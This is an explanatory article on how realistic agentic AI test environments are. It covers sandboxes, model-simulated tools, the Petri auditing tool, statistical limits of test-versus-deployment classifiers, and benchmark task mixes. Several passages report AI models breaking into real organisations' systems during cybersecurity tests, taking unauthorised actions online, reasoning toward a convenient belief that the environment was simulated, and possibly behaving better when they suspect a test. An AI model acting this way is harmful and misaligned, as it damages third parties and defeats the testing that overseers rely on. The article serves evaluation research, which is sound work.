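# Measuring how realistic agentic test environments are compared with real deployments

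## How agents are tested and what the tests stand in for

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using software tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system that can plan and act in complex environments with limited human input. Companies that develop agents and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute test them before release. Most of this testing takes place in a test environment, which consists of a task, files, tools, users and instructions that someone invented or assembled for the test. Testers want to know how the agent will act in deployment, when people or organisations use it for their own purposes and with real consequences. To draw conclusions about deployment, they have to assume that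 the agent would act there roughly as it did in the test. That assumption looks safer the more closely the test environment resembles deployment, and researchers have begun to measure the resemblance.

### One task from start to finish

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent that her program prints the wrong month on invoices. The agent's language model can only produce text. The software around it, called the scaffold (some authors say harness), passes the model her instruction, a system prompt containing standing instructions, and a list of available tools. The model responds with a tool call, a short structured request to open a file. The scaffold opens the file and returns its contents as the tool result. The model then calls a tool to run the program's tests, and the scaffold runs them and returns the output, which shows that one test failed. Through further tool calls, the model edits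 one line and runs the tests again. It then writes a final message to the developer, explaining that the code had counted months from zero. The transcript is the full record of the run: instructions, messages, tool calls, tool results and, where the model's developer makes it available, the reasoning the model wrote between steps.

Real sessions run longer than tests, and users often intervene in them. In *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026), sessions collected from GitHub's agent service averaged 45.6 tool calls, about 40% of them file operations and 37% shell commands. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found that developers corrected their agents, reported failures or interrupted in half of all turns.

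An agent learns about its surroundings only through messages and tool results. A tester can therefore replace the real world to different degrees. They can run real software in a sandbox, write an imitation of it, or have another model write the text that the software would have returned.

### Three kinds of test environment

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that if testers instead run a new model on live systems, the harms they hope to forecast, such as leaked data or damaging changes, could happen during the test.

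Tests that run real software in a container come closest to the live system. A container is a package of files and programs that runs on a host computer but stays separate from the rest of it. Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark for command-line work, uses containers. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), it has 89 hand-crafted tasks, each with a written instruction, a container, a set of automatic checks and a reference solution. Commands actually run, so the error messages are real, and every run can start from identical files. The main expense is paying people to write and verify each task. Anything outside the container, such as colleagues, customers or a company's cloud account, is missing.

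The safety of cybersecurity tests depends on isolating them from real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration left some test machines connected to the internet, and that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations after their instructions had described the environment as a simulation. Cutting every connection would prevent this, but it would make the environment less like the networks it imitates. Anthropic asks for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

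Hand-coded copies of services avoid that exposure. Programmers build an imitation of an online shop or an email service, with invented accounts, for the agent to use. The research firm SemiAnalysis puts the price at about $20,000 per website and reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of such sites to train its ChatGPT Agent. Other suppliers have copied Slack, Salesforce and Gmail. The buyer pays once and reuses the copy for later models. These copies were used mainly for training, but they also suit testing, because an operator can reset the site to the same state before each run and the agent's mistakes don't affect real customers. However, a copy contains only the pages and faults that its programmers thought of, so an agent that leaves the expected path soon tries something the copy doesn't support.

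The easiest method to set up has another language model play the tools, the user or both. If the agent asks to delete a production database, the second model writes back a plausible confirmation, but no database is deleted. A paragraph of description can replace weeks of programming. The test is harder to repeat, however, because the simulating model invents new files for each run unless the tester specifies the details in advance. Two runs may therefore involve different codebases. The quality of the simulation also varies. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found that a simulating model without enough guidance could supply suspiciously convenient tools, return results that looked obviously fake, or fail to act like a realistic user.

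Many recent environments mix these methods. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* describes an add-on that runs a real scaffold, with its own system prompt and tool definitions, inside a container, but intercepts most tool calls and has a model write the results. In part of their work, Williams and colleagues instead gave the simulating model a copy of the real codebase in a container, where it could execute the agent's commands and pass on the output.

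### How an automated audit with Petri works

Much of the research on realism examines transcripts from Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), a testing tool in which a model plays the environment. Anthropic released Petri as open-source software in October 2025, with a pilot run of 111 scenarios on 14 models. Anthropic has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has now handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software.

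An audit begins with a seed instruction, a short description of the scenario. The example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes a user who is entering a manic episode without realising it and tries to win support for destructive plans. The auditor, a model that runs the simulation, uses the seed to plan the scenario. It then writes a system prompt for the target (the model under test), declares any tools the scenario needs, and sends an opening message. In the example, the user has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account that night and drive to Nevada.

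The target receives the system prompt, the message and the tool definitions, but no information about the seed or the auditor's plan. The auditor reads the target's reply, then writes either another user message or the result of a tool call. The two models alternate until the auditor ends the conversation or reaches the turn limit, which is 30 by default.

The auditor can also roll the conversation back. If the target urges the user to talk to someone they trust before acting, the auditor may return to an earlier point, drop the detail about the savings and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip. The rollback removes the abandoned branch from the target's context, but the auditor keeps the whole history, including the target's objection, and can use it to shape the next attempt.

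When the conversation ends, a third model, the judge, reads the transcript with its branch points marked. It scores each dimension of behaviour, such as unprompted sycophancy, from 1 to 10 and justifies the score by citing particular messages. A few dimensions grade the audit itself. One rates how plausible the scenario looks, and another flags cases where the auditor failed to carry out a valid scenario. Meridian Labs advises users to check these before trusting the rest. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool has more than 170 built-in seeds and 38 dimensions, and a full run typically takes a few hours.

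Rolling back makes the results harder to count. If the target remarks in one branch that it seems to be in a test, and the auditor rolls back and gets a second branch without the remark, it is unclear whether the run should count as one in which the target noticed. Souly and colleagues report three figures rather than choosing one: the outcome in the last branch, whether it occurred in any branch, and its average over all branches. The last-branch figure partly measures the auditor's skill at finding a branch without the remark. For harmful behaviour, the auditor instead searches for a branch in which the target gives in, so the share of audits that end in harmful behaviour is a poor guide to how often ordinary conversations would.

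### Capability and propensity

Terminal-Bench and Petri also differ in what they are used to measure. A capability test measures what an agent can do when it tries, such as whether it can repair a program. A propensity test measures what an agent tends to do when it has several options, such as whether it will deceive its user or ignore a restriction that keeps it from finishing a task. To look for such tendencies, Anthropic researchers think up situations in which an agent's failure would plausibly do harm, write them as simulated deployments, and run them in Petri. An unrealistic environment can spoil both kinds of test, but in different ways.

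A capability benchmark may give an agent a bug that an open-source project has already fixed. If the container includes the project's later version history, the agent can find the fix there, and Kirgis and colleagues list cases in which agents did so. The score then counts a copied fix as a success, though a developer with a new bug has no later version to copy from. Scores can also be too low. Kirgis and colleagues cite evaluations in which errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and others in which adding missing tools frequently raised performance by over 10%. Faults of this kind usually show up in the transcript, and a tester who finds one can fix the environment and rerun the test.

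Propensity is harder to test because the result depends on how the target interprets its situation. Anthropic simulated one of the break-ins described above using its internal auditing scaffold, which is similar to Petri but more elaborate. The agent had to find a hidden piece of data in a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the original incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

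The newer models acted harmfully only when they had stated, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, so the last two figures do not measure how likely either model is to attack a stranger's computer. Anthropic says this inference may have been reasonable, since the messages from supposed humans were written by a language model and could read that way. It also says the models may have reasoned their way to a convenient belief when faced with an impossible task. The simulation cannot distinguish between these explanations. Anthropic adds that the rates are probably higher than a fixed environment would produce, because the auditor actively tried to elicit misbehaviour, and that it does not know how often such conditions arise in deployment. The finding that Mythos 5 behaved worse than its successors is more reliable than any of the percentages. Tests can also understate misbehaviour,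 since a model with evaluation awareness, the ability or tendency to recognise a test, might behave better under test than in deployment.

### What there is to compare a test with

Measuring realism requires a sample of real use, and access to such samples is very uneven. The richest are private production logs, a company's records of its own users' conversations. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, but their sample covered only users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. It also left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and all traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. Outsiders generally get statistics rather than conversations. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026) draws on 121 million model calls from Microsoft 365, but its data exclude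 what users asked and what the models answered.

However, an organisation that uses agents can study its own logs. Souly and colleagues reconstructed transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute's internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) used 25 transcripts of the first author's own work as one comparison set in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*.

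Any researcher can use donated coding sessions. SWE-chat, built by Baumann and colleagues, holds almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public code repositories whose owners installed a logging tool. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines an earlier release of SWE-chat with 14,789 sessions that developers exported with another tool, SpecStory, and left in public repositories. Donors are not typical users. Baumann and colleagues describe theirs as early adopters, and about 69% of their data comes from Claude Code. Richards and colleagues add that SWE-chat over-represents successful sessions, because it includes a session only if the developer saves the log alongside the code.

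The AgentLogs dataset does not rely on donated logs, because GitHub publicly displays its cloud agents' logs on public repositories. It contains 635,886 sessions, including failed ones. Nearly all of them come from GitHub's Copilot, and the dataset excludes work on private repositories or on developers' own machines. A smaller collection, *Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (2026), covers 7,581 proposed code changes and shows that developers assign the same issue to Copilot several times as a way of exploring. Benchmarks with one run per task do not capture this habit.

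Public chat collections cover a wider range of human purposes than coding logs but contain hardly any agent work. The best known, WildChat, dates from 2023 and 2024, when its creators offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for consent to publish the anonymised conversations. According to *TraceLab* (2026), such collections lack the long accumulated context and frequent tool calls of coding-agent sessions. They do include people in trouble and people asking for harmful things, both mostly missing from coding logs. Kissane and colleagues worried that a judge comparing audits with ordinary coding sessions could identify the audits by their high stakes alone, so they assembled a second comparison set of ten Claude Code transcripts, ten WildChat conversations with harmful requests, and ten with users in unusual or vulnerable situations.

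## Four meanings of "realistic"

A tester can compare test transcripts with a sample of real use in several ways, and the results may disagree. Someone who calls a test environment realistic may mean that its tasks are representative of real use, that its tools and users behave like real ones, that the agent can't distinguish it from deployment, or that its results predict what happens in deployment. An environment can have any one of these properties without the other three.

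### Each property without the others

A test has task realism when its tasks are representative of deployment, with the same kinds of request in the same proportions. This is a property of the whole set of tasks, and collecting real requests doesn't guarantee it. For example, Williams and colleagues describe OpenAI's Challenging Prompts evaluations as consisting of production prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. These prompts come from real use, but a far larger share of them are troublesome than in normal traffic.

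Suppose instead that a tester draws requests at random from a company's coding logs and uses a model that simulates the tool responses poorly. Every command succeeds, and half the files contain a comment where the code should be. The tasks are representative, but the agent can easily detect that the files are fake. Because no command fails, the tester also can't use the results to predict how the agent handles failure.

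Environment realism is the degree to which an action gets the result it would have got in deployment from the same starting point, including error messages and impatient users. Testers assess it with the task held fixed. A container running real software can be faithful in almost everything it covers and still be used for a task that nobody would have at work, such as an exam puzzle whose answer must go into a file called solution.py. Williams and colleagues found that a model classifying transcripts as tests or real use relied largely on cues of that kind. A high score on such puzzles is also weak evidence of how well an agent would maintain a ten-year-old billing system.

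An environment is indistinguishable to a model when the model can do no better than chance at telling whether it is a test. This depends on what the model knows. For example, a simulated hospital booking system might let an agent delete a month of appointments with one command, when the real product would require a supervisor's password. Hospital staff also almost never ask for a whole month to be cleared. A model unfamiliar with the product can't tell that this is a test, even though the task is unusual and the system's response is wrong. The test therefore produces far more deletions than the real product would allow.

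Predictive validity means that test results forecast results in deployment. An optician's chart looks nothing like a road, but it helps predict who can read road signs. Similarly, a set of short artificial exercises, openly labelled as a test and with canned tool replies, might rank ten models in the order in which they later succeed at office work. The same exercises might not predict how often any of the models will delete the wrong file, so anyone claiming predictive validity has to say which result the test predicts.

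Kirgis and colleagues use "external validity" for the step from a measured capability to real-world usefulness, and "internal validity" for whether the score reflects the capability at all. Which of the two a flaw affects depends on what the test is meant to measure. For example, a spending limit that stops the agent early is a fault of internal validity if the benchmark is supposed to measure hacking ability in general. If the benchmark is supposed to measure one model under that particular limit, the limit becomes a problem only when someone applies the score to a deployment with a larger budget.

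A release decision depends on predictive validity. The other three properties matter to that decision mainly as reasons to expect accurate forecasts. For indistinguishability, this connection can be stated exactly.

### What a classifier's accuracy guarantees

Let P be the distribution of transcripts that the test produces, and Q the distribution that deployment produces. Let A be any set of transcripts, such as those in which the agent deletes a file without asking. P(A) is the frequency of transcripts from A in the test, and Q(A) is their frequency in deployment. The total variation distance (TV) between P and Q is the largest gap between P(A) and Q(A) for any choice of A. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

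A classifier that labels transcripts as "test" or "deployment" also picks out a set, namely the transcripts it labels "test". Call that set A. The classifier is right about a share P(A) of the test transcripts and a share 1 − Q(A) of the deployment transcripts. Its balanced accuracy is the average of the two shares:

(P(A) + 1 − Q(A)) / 2 = (1 + P(A) − Q(A)) / 2

The best possible classifier chooses the A with the largest gap, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + TV)/2. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (Tao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the equivalent error rate, (1 − TV)/2, to check how closely synthetic data match real data. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) derives the same formula for a theory of safety testing.

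TV also limits how far any measurement can shift between test and deployment. For a behaviour that either occurs or doesn't, the two frequencies are P(A) and Q(A), which by definition differ by at most TV. If TV is 0.05, a behaviour found in 20% of test transcripts must occur in 15% to 25% of deployment transcripts. For a graded score between 0 and 1, the average score equals the share of transcripts above a threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The two shares differ by at most TV at each threshold, so the average scores do too. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) gives the general version for bounded functions.

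If no possible observer could distinguish a test environment from deployment, the environment would therefore also have predictive validity for anything a transcript records. It might still fail to predict consequences outside the transcript, such as damage to a stranger's server that the agent never sees.

A high TV does not imply that an agent will behave differently in tests and deployment. If every test prompt carried a serial number and no deployment prompt did, TV would be 1, but an agent that ignored the number would behave identically in both. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied 37 open-weight models and found that their ability to detect tests varied independently of their tendency to behave differently because of them. Twenty-four of the models detected tests better than chance. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests,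 changing how the request was framed had a significant effect in only 21 of 140 comparisons, though in the worst one compliance rose by 30 percentage points. A model's detection score is therefore a poor substitute for measuring whether its behaviour changes.

### Why a failed classifier proves little

The best possible classifier isn't available, so testers use a person or a language model as the judge, and either can miss a pattern that separates the two sets. A judge's true balanced accuracy, b, can't exceed (1 + TV)/2, so TV ≥ 2b − 1. The judge's accuracy thus gives a lower bound on the total variation distance (TV) but no upper bound.

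A judge that separates test transcripts from real ones can show that TV is large. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to label transcripts, and it classified at least 98.9% of those from every group of traditional evaluations as tests, against 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. Leaving sampling error aside, TV is therefore at least 0.93. A judge that scores 50% shows only that TV is at least 0, which is true of any two distributions. A stronger judge, or the same judge given a hint about what to look for, might still separate the same transcripts. Tao and colleagues treat two sets as similar only if no classifier yields a large lower bound, which is a reason to try several judges and to help them as much as possible.

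Even when TV is very small and correctly measured, a rare behaviour can be far more common in deployment than in tests. At a TV of 0.01, the best possible classifier is right 50.5% of the time, and a tester would need nearly 40,000 labelled transcripts to show, at the usual 95% level, that it does better than guessing. An error of 0.01 hardly matters for a behaviour that occurs in a fifth of transcripts. But if each transcript covers one turn and a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 test turns, the bound allows it to occur about once in 100 turns in deployment, a thousand times as often.

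Williams and colleagues forecast that one misbehaviour would occur in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, and later found it in 35.2. A 21-fold error like this can occur at a total variation distance (TV) of about 0.0003, where the best classifier would be right 50.02% of the time. Ruling out such errors would require a limit on the ratio between the two frequencies, which accuracy scores don't provide.

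Srivastava analyses a related danger, a behaviour whose trigger is rare in tests and common in deployment. One of his examples is a self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads and bought by someone who lives where it snows. If the trigger appears in one test input in 100,000, a tester who runs 10,000 random inputs has about a 90% chance of never meeting it. The tester would need about 300,000 inputs for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once. TV is large here, and a judge who knew that snow mattered would notice the difference immediately, but one who didn't know what to look for might call the two sets of roads alike.

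### Suspicion that comes from the task

A model may suspect a test because of the task it is given or because of how its environment responds. Souly and colleagues call these task-driven and environment-driven awareness. In their scenarios, a model works as a research assistant at an AI company and is given tasks such as helping to make a model less inclined to preserve itself. Such a request could arouse suspicion however well the simulation imitates the company's files. In their comparisons, models could barely tell ordinary coding tasks run in an improved simulator from real sessions, but they still picked out the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were so high.

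Souly and colleagues argue that a test can still represent what a model does in deployment even if the tasks themselves make the model suspect a test. This holds if deployment contains the same tasks in the same proportions, because they will arouse similar suspicion there. Suppose a certain request makes an agent suspect a test in 40% of cases, and the agent then works more carefully. It would do the same in 40% of cases in deployment, so the test would correctly measure how careful it is. But if the agent took extra care because a file looked fake, it would have no such reason in deployment, and the test would make it look more careful than it is.

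The argument depends on its condition. Souly and colleagues concede that many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform in deployment. A weaker condition, that the agent would react the same way when such a task first comes up in deployment, is more plausible. But by then the agent might have months of notes from working with the same team, or standing instructions that describe such work as routine. Either could remove a doubt that the agent would have in a fresh test session. Its suspicion would then depend on both the task and the environment, and a test that reproduced only the task would not measure it accurately.

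The argument is also only about measurement. If an agent suspects it is being tested as much in deployment as in tests, the forecast stays accurate, but an agent that mistakes real work for a test can still do damage.

### When real use looks like a test

GPT-5.2 labelled 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations as tests, and these are a hard case for any definition of "realistic". According to Williams and colleagues, they largely came from users who were informally trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments. Both count as deployment, because these people were using the model for their own purposes. Removing such conversations to make a test look more natural would make its tasks less representative of deployment.

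A good test should therefore arouse suspicion about as often as deployment does, and deployment may sometimes arouse it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model called Beam, applies this standard to verbalised evaluation awareness, meaning statements in a model's reasoning or output that it may be in a test. The report compares the rate of such statements in safety evaluations with the normal rate on deployment prompts. The rates were consistent except in the evaluation that used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. The report adds that a model's failure to mention a test isn't evidence that it is unaware of one.

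The cybersecurity tests that went wrong in 2026 are an even harder case. Breaking into an invented company is not a typical deployment task, but once the models were online, the responses they received were perfectly faithful because real systems produced them. Two of the Claude models nevertheless described the real internet as the simulation their instructions had mentioned, whereas testers usually worry that an agent will recognize a simulation.

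In September, Anthropic examined whether Claude Mythos 5 could have recognised that the evidence it saw during its incident came from real systems. Researchers showed separate instances of the model each tool result from the incident, one at a time and without the preceding context. Those instances labelled 79% of the results as likely to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated the results as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It had described them as part of the simulation in 72% of actions and had not addressed the question in the other 27%. The gap was smaller for an internal research model during the part of its run when it was debating whether the evidence was real. Separate instances read 66% of that evidence as real, while the model itself had read 31% that way.

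A detection test that presents evidence piece by piece would have measured the 79%. That figure describes the model's detection ability, and it would have poorly predicted what the same model wrote while pursuing a goal. Anthropic suggests that one reason models lean towards "simulated" is that many training environments are simulations, so models may favour that conclusion when unsure. If so, some agents will also mistake deployment for a test, and testers can't assume that real use is free of the suspicion they are trying to remove.

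What a model writes about its situation may also differ from what it believes, if belief is the right word. In July, Anthropic explained the incidents by saying that the models had mostly held a false belief about whether the environment was real. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements alone, and that their reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated. Tools for interpreting Mythos 5's internal activity found a faint sign of doubt that the model had not written down. Of 234 actions in which its reasoning called the environment simulated, 44 carried an internal signal that the environment was real. Anthropic regards this evidence as inconclusive. Studies of realism should record whether a model labelled evidence on request or commented on it while working, because the same model can give opposite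 answers.

### Do sandboxes give up too much validity?

Researchers disagree about how much validity a test loses when a controlled sandbox cuts it off from live systems.

Critics can point to scores that don't carry over to real work. Kirgis and colleagues cite a study in which software project maintainers would have rejected half of the solutions that passed SWE-Bench, a benchmark of real programming issues with automatic checks. They also cite web agents whose improvements in other skills helped little because they kept getting stopped by pop-ups and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to block bots. An environment without such obstacles would have hidden the problem. Anthropic's pre-release testing had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and also had no permitted solution, and the testing didn't predict the incidents.

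Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, defend controlled tests when the purpose of a score is to show which of two models is better, because both models then need the same conditions. BrowseComp, a benchmark for finding information on the web, uses the live internet, so its results depend on the search service and on which pages exist that day. A model may answer wrongly because a page is missing. BrowseComp-Plus rules this out by replacing the web with a fixed collection of documents. Zhu and colleagues compare such tests to wind tunnels, where engineers can rank two wing shapes because the airflow is the same for both, but the ranking isn't guaranteed to hold in conditions they haven't tried. They also argue that control doesn't always reduce realism, and cite WebArena, a set of self-hosted websites, as both realistic and repeatable.

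In their view, controlled and live tests support different claims, and neither can replace the other. A test in a fixed set-up supports the claim that one model outperformed another in that set-up, while a trial of complete agents on live services supports a claim about those agents under the conditions they met. To find out how far a result extends, a tester can run the same agent on the live web, on a frozen copy and on copies from several dates, then report the range of scores.

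This is a good answer for comparisons between models, but a company deciding whether to release an agent needs to know how often the agent will cause harm, which a sandbox ranking doesn't show. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the conditions doesn't show that the tasks measure the right thing, and they leave the extension to safety tests for further study.

Live testing carries its own risks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, with its cybersecurity safeguards switched off, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. Yet only the test's environment was real. Few customers ask for a cyberattack, and none would have had the model without its safeguards, so the rate of such actions in the test cannot be used to estimate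 the rate in deployment.

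## Whether test tasks match the tasks agents are given

Some test tasks, such as attacking a server, are clearly rare in real use, but it is harder to tell how far an ordinary benchmark departs from the requests that agents receive. To measure the difference, a tester chooses a taxonomy, which is a fixed list of task types, and sorts both the test's tasks and a sample of real work into those types. Coverage is the proportion of types that appear in the test. It doesn't account for how often each type appears, so a test with 99 coding tasks and one tax return covers both types, even if half of the real work is tax returns. The tester therefore also compares each type's share of the test with its share of the real work.

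The total variation distance from the previous section can also summarise the differences in share, if it is calculated on task types rather than whole transcripts. It is half the sum of the absolute differences. If coding makes up 80% of a test and 40% of deployment, and office work makes up the rest of each, the distance is (0.4 + 0.4)/2 = 0.4. Someone who knew only a task's type could then tell test from deployment with a balanced accuracy of 70%. The distance between full transcripts is at least as large, since a transcript reveals the task's type.

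### Benchmarks compared with the US labour market

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, made this comparison for 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. They classified work using two taxonomies from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations and the activities each one involves. The first sorts work by domain into 23 job families, such as management or legal work, which divide into occupations and then into individual tasks. The second sorts work by skill into 41 activities, such as getting information. To represent real work, they used government figures on how many people each occupation employs and what it pays.

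The researchers used GPT-5 to label each task with every domain and skill in the taxonomy that applied, based on the task's instructions. To save money, they drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in small batches and stopped when new batches added little coverage. The final set had 10,288 tasks, including 300 of the 16,833 in WorkArena, a benchmark of office software tasks.

Together the benchmarks covered 13 of the 23 job families (56.5% of the domain taxonomy) and 35 of the 41 activities (85.4% of the skill taxonomy). Having more tasks did little to widen coverage. SWE-bench, with 2,294 tasks, reached three job families, while GDPval, with 220 professional tasks, reached eleven. Some of the ten missing families matter less, because O\*NET includes manual occupations that a software agent couldn't do.

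The differences in share were larger. Computing and mathematics dominated the benchmarks but account for only 7.6% of US employment. Wang and colleagues classed 88% of management work and 70% of legal work as digital, but these fields made up only 1.4% and 0.3% of the benchmark examples. Among skills, the benchmarks concentrated on getting information and working with computers, which represent 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by how much the skill matters in it. They rarely tested dealing with other people, which most jobs require. Wang and colleagues attribute these gaps to convenience, because designers prefer tasks that they can state in a few sentences and check automatically.

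The reliability of these figures depends partly on how well GPT-5 sorted the tasks. It found a valid domain for 91.2% of tasks and a valid skill for 95.5%. The paper gives two accounts of the human check. The main text reports 90.9% agreement on domains and 89.3% on skills for 90 tasks, while an appendix reports 92% and 93% for 20 tasks from each benchmark. According to the appendix, annotators judged GPT-5's answers rather than sorting the tasks themselves, which tends to raise agreement. Some tasks also have no single right answer. For example, "Build a music recommendation system" could belong to media or computing.

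Errors of this size can't explain why computing dominates, but they make the smallest shares unreliable. If GPT-5 had misclassified one in 200 computing tasks as legal, those mistakes could account for most of the legal category. The shares are also based on the number of sampled tasks and don't reflect how much developers rely on each benchmark. A company that tests every new model on SWE-bench and ignores the other 42 benchmarks is testing far more narrowly than the combined figures suggest.

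### Employment and agent use

A forecast about an agent should be based on the mix of requests the agent will receive, which employment figures don't measure. If half of those requests are for code, half of the test tasks should be coding tasks, even if few people work as programmers. Wang and colleagues show which parts of the economy benchmark designers neglect. To find out whether benchmarks misrepresent what agents do, researchers would have to sort records of agent use into the same categories as the benchmark tasks.

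Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026), in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, matched chatbot conversations from an enlarged release of the WildChat collection to O\*NET tasks. A language model classified 789,768 of about 1.67 million distinct English conversations (47%) as work-related and summarised what each user wanted. A second model found the three O\*NET tasks closest in meaning to each summary, and a third model removed poor matches. The conversations were much more concentrated in the arts, business, finance, programming, mathematics and science than the US economy is. Legal services had the lowest use of any white-collar field, as Anthropic had also found among its own users.

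By this measure, the shortage of legal tasks in benchmarks looks less like an error. But poor results or client confidentiality rules may be why lawyers make little use of chatbots. A better agent could lead lawyers to make more requests, and a test that copied last year's requests would then contain too little legal work.

The answer also depends on whose records a researcher sorts. Somerstep and colleagues gave the most weight to the arts and found that 0.4% of occupations used AI for at least three-quarters of their tasks. Anthropic's index gave the most weight to computer science and put that figure at 4%. WildChat records what people asked a free chatbot, and people may hand different work to an agent that can edit files or send email. The public agent sessions in SWE-chat and AgentLogs come from coding tools, so they can show which coding tasks people delegate but not how much of all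 agent work is coding. A company with its own production logs can do better if it keeps them current, because the conversation prefixes it might replay also change over time.

Some benchmark designers reject representativeness as a goal. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose domains by their share of GDP or from O\*NET, because AI's effects are uneven. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in eleven fields where they expect the strongest models to matter most, including chip design and quantitative trading, and it deliberately leaves out government and real estate. This is a reasonable way to track what the strongest models can do, but the results give a customer's success rate only if the customer's requests have the same mix of tasks.

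### Reweighting a test to match deployment

A tester who knows the mix of tasks in deployment can correct a test's overall score without rerunning the test. Suppose a test has 80 coding tasks and 20 office tasks, and an agent succeeds at 70% of the coding tasks and 40% of the office tasks. Its overall score is 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%, but coding is only 40% of requests in deployment. To correct the score, the tester weights each task by its type's share of deployment divided by that type's share of the test.

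| Task type | Tasks in test | Success rate | Share of deployment | Weight of each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 80 | 70% | 40% | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 |
| Office | 20 | 40% | 60% | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 |

The reweighted score is 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 40% = 52%, so the original score overstated the agent's expected success by 12 percentage points.

The correction costs precision, because 20 office tasks now determine 60% of the result. A standard formula, due to the statistician Leslie Kish, estimates how many equally weighted tasks would be about as informative. It divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights:

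(80 × 0.5 + 20 × 3)² / (80 × 0.5² + 20 × 3²) = 10,000 / 200 = 50

The effective sample size has fallen from 100 to 50, so the 95% margin of error grows from about 9 points either side to more than 13, even if the tester knows the deployment shares exactly. Money for new tasks would be better spent on office tasks than on coding tasks, because 60 more office tasks would cut the margin to under 8 points, while 60 more coding tasks would leave it at about 13.

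The mix of tasks can also change which of two models scores higher. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. A company that wanted only a coding agent and followed the overall ranking would have chosen the model that scored lower on software engineering.

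### What reweighting cannot repair

Reweighting can't correct for a type of task that the test lacks. Suppose a tenth of deployment tasks are legal work, which the test doesn't include, and the 52% success rate holds for the rest. The overall success rate could then be anywhere from 47% to 57%, and testing more coding or office tasks won't narrow that range. The gap is more serious for rare harms. If an agent wrongly deletes files in 0.1% of tasks of the tested types, the untested tenth could in principle raise the overall rate to just over 10%.

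Reweighting also assumes that test tasks of each type are like deployment tasks of that type, but the test tasks may be much easier. In a sample from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench, the original human fixes changed about 17 lines of code on average. In an earlier, harder sample of real programming work, the average was over 500. Both samples count as coding, but a success rate on the first is weak evidence of how an agent would do on the second. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) raise the same concern about three benchmarks of professional work, including GDPval. The benchmarks' tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so Brand and Burnham wouldn't take even high scores as evidence that an agent could do a whole job.

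Test tasks and real tasks of the same type can also differ in how familiar they are to the model. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) warns of increasing contamination, meaning that models' training data included benchmark material. OpenAI recommends SWE-bench Pro instead, but switching adds little variety in the kinds of work tested. Wang and colleagues found that SWE-bench Pro reached four job families, compared with three for SWE-bench.

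A tester can split types more finely, for example by separating short bug fixes from large rewrites, but each finer type has fewer tasks, and some have none. O\*NET lists 5,806 tasks that involve computers, so a benchmark of a few hundred items would have no item for nearly all of them. Matching topics also doesn't help when designers picked items because of how models handled them. OpenAI's Challenging Prompts would still be unusually troublesome if a tester matched every topic to its share of normal traffic.

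### Vague requests and untidy data

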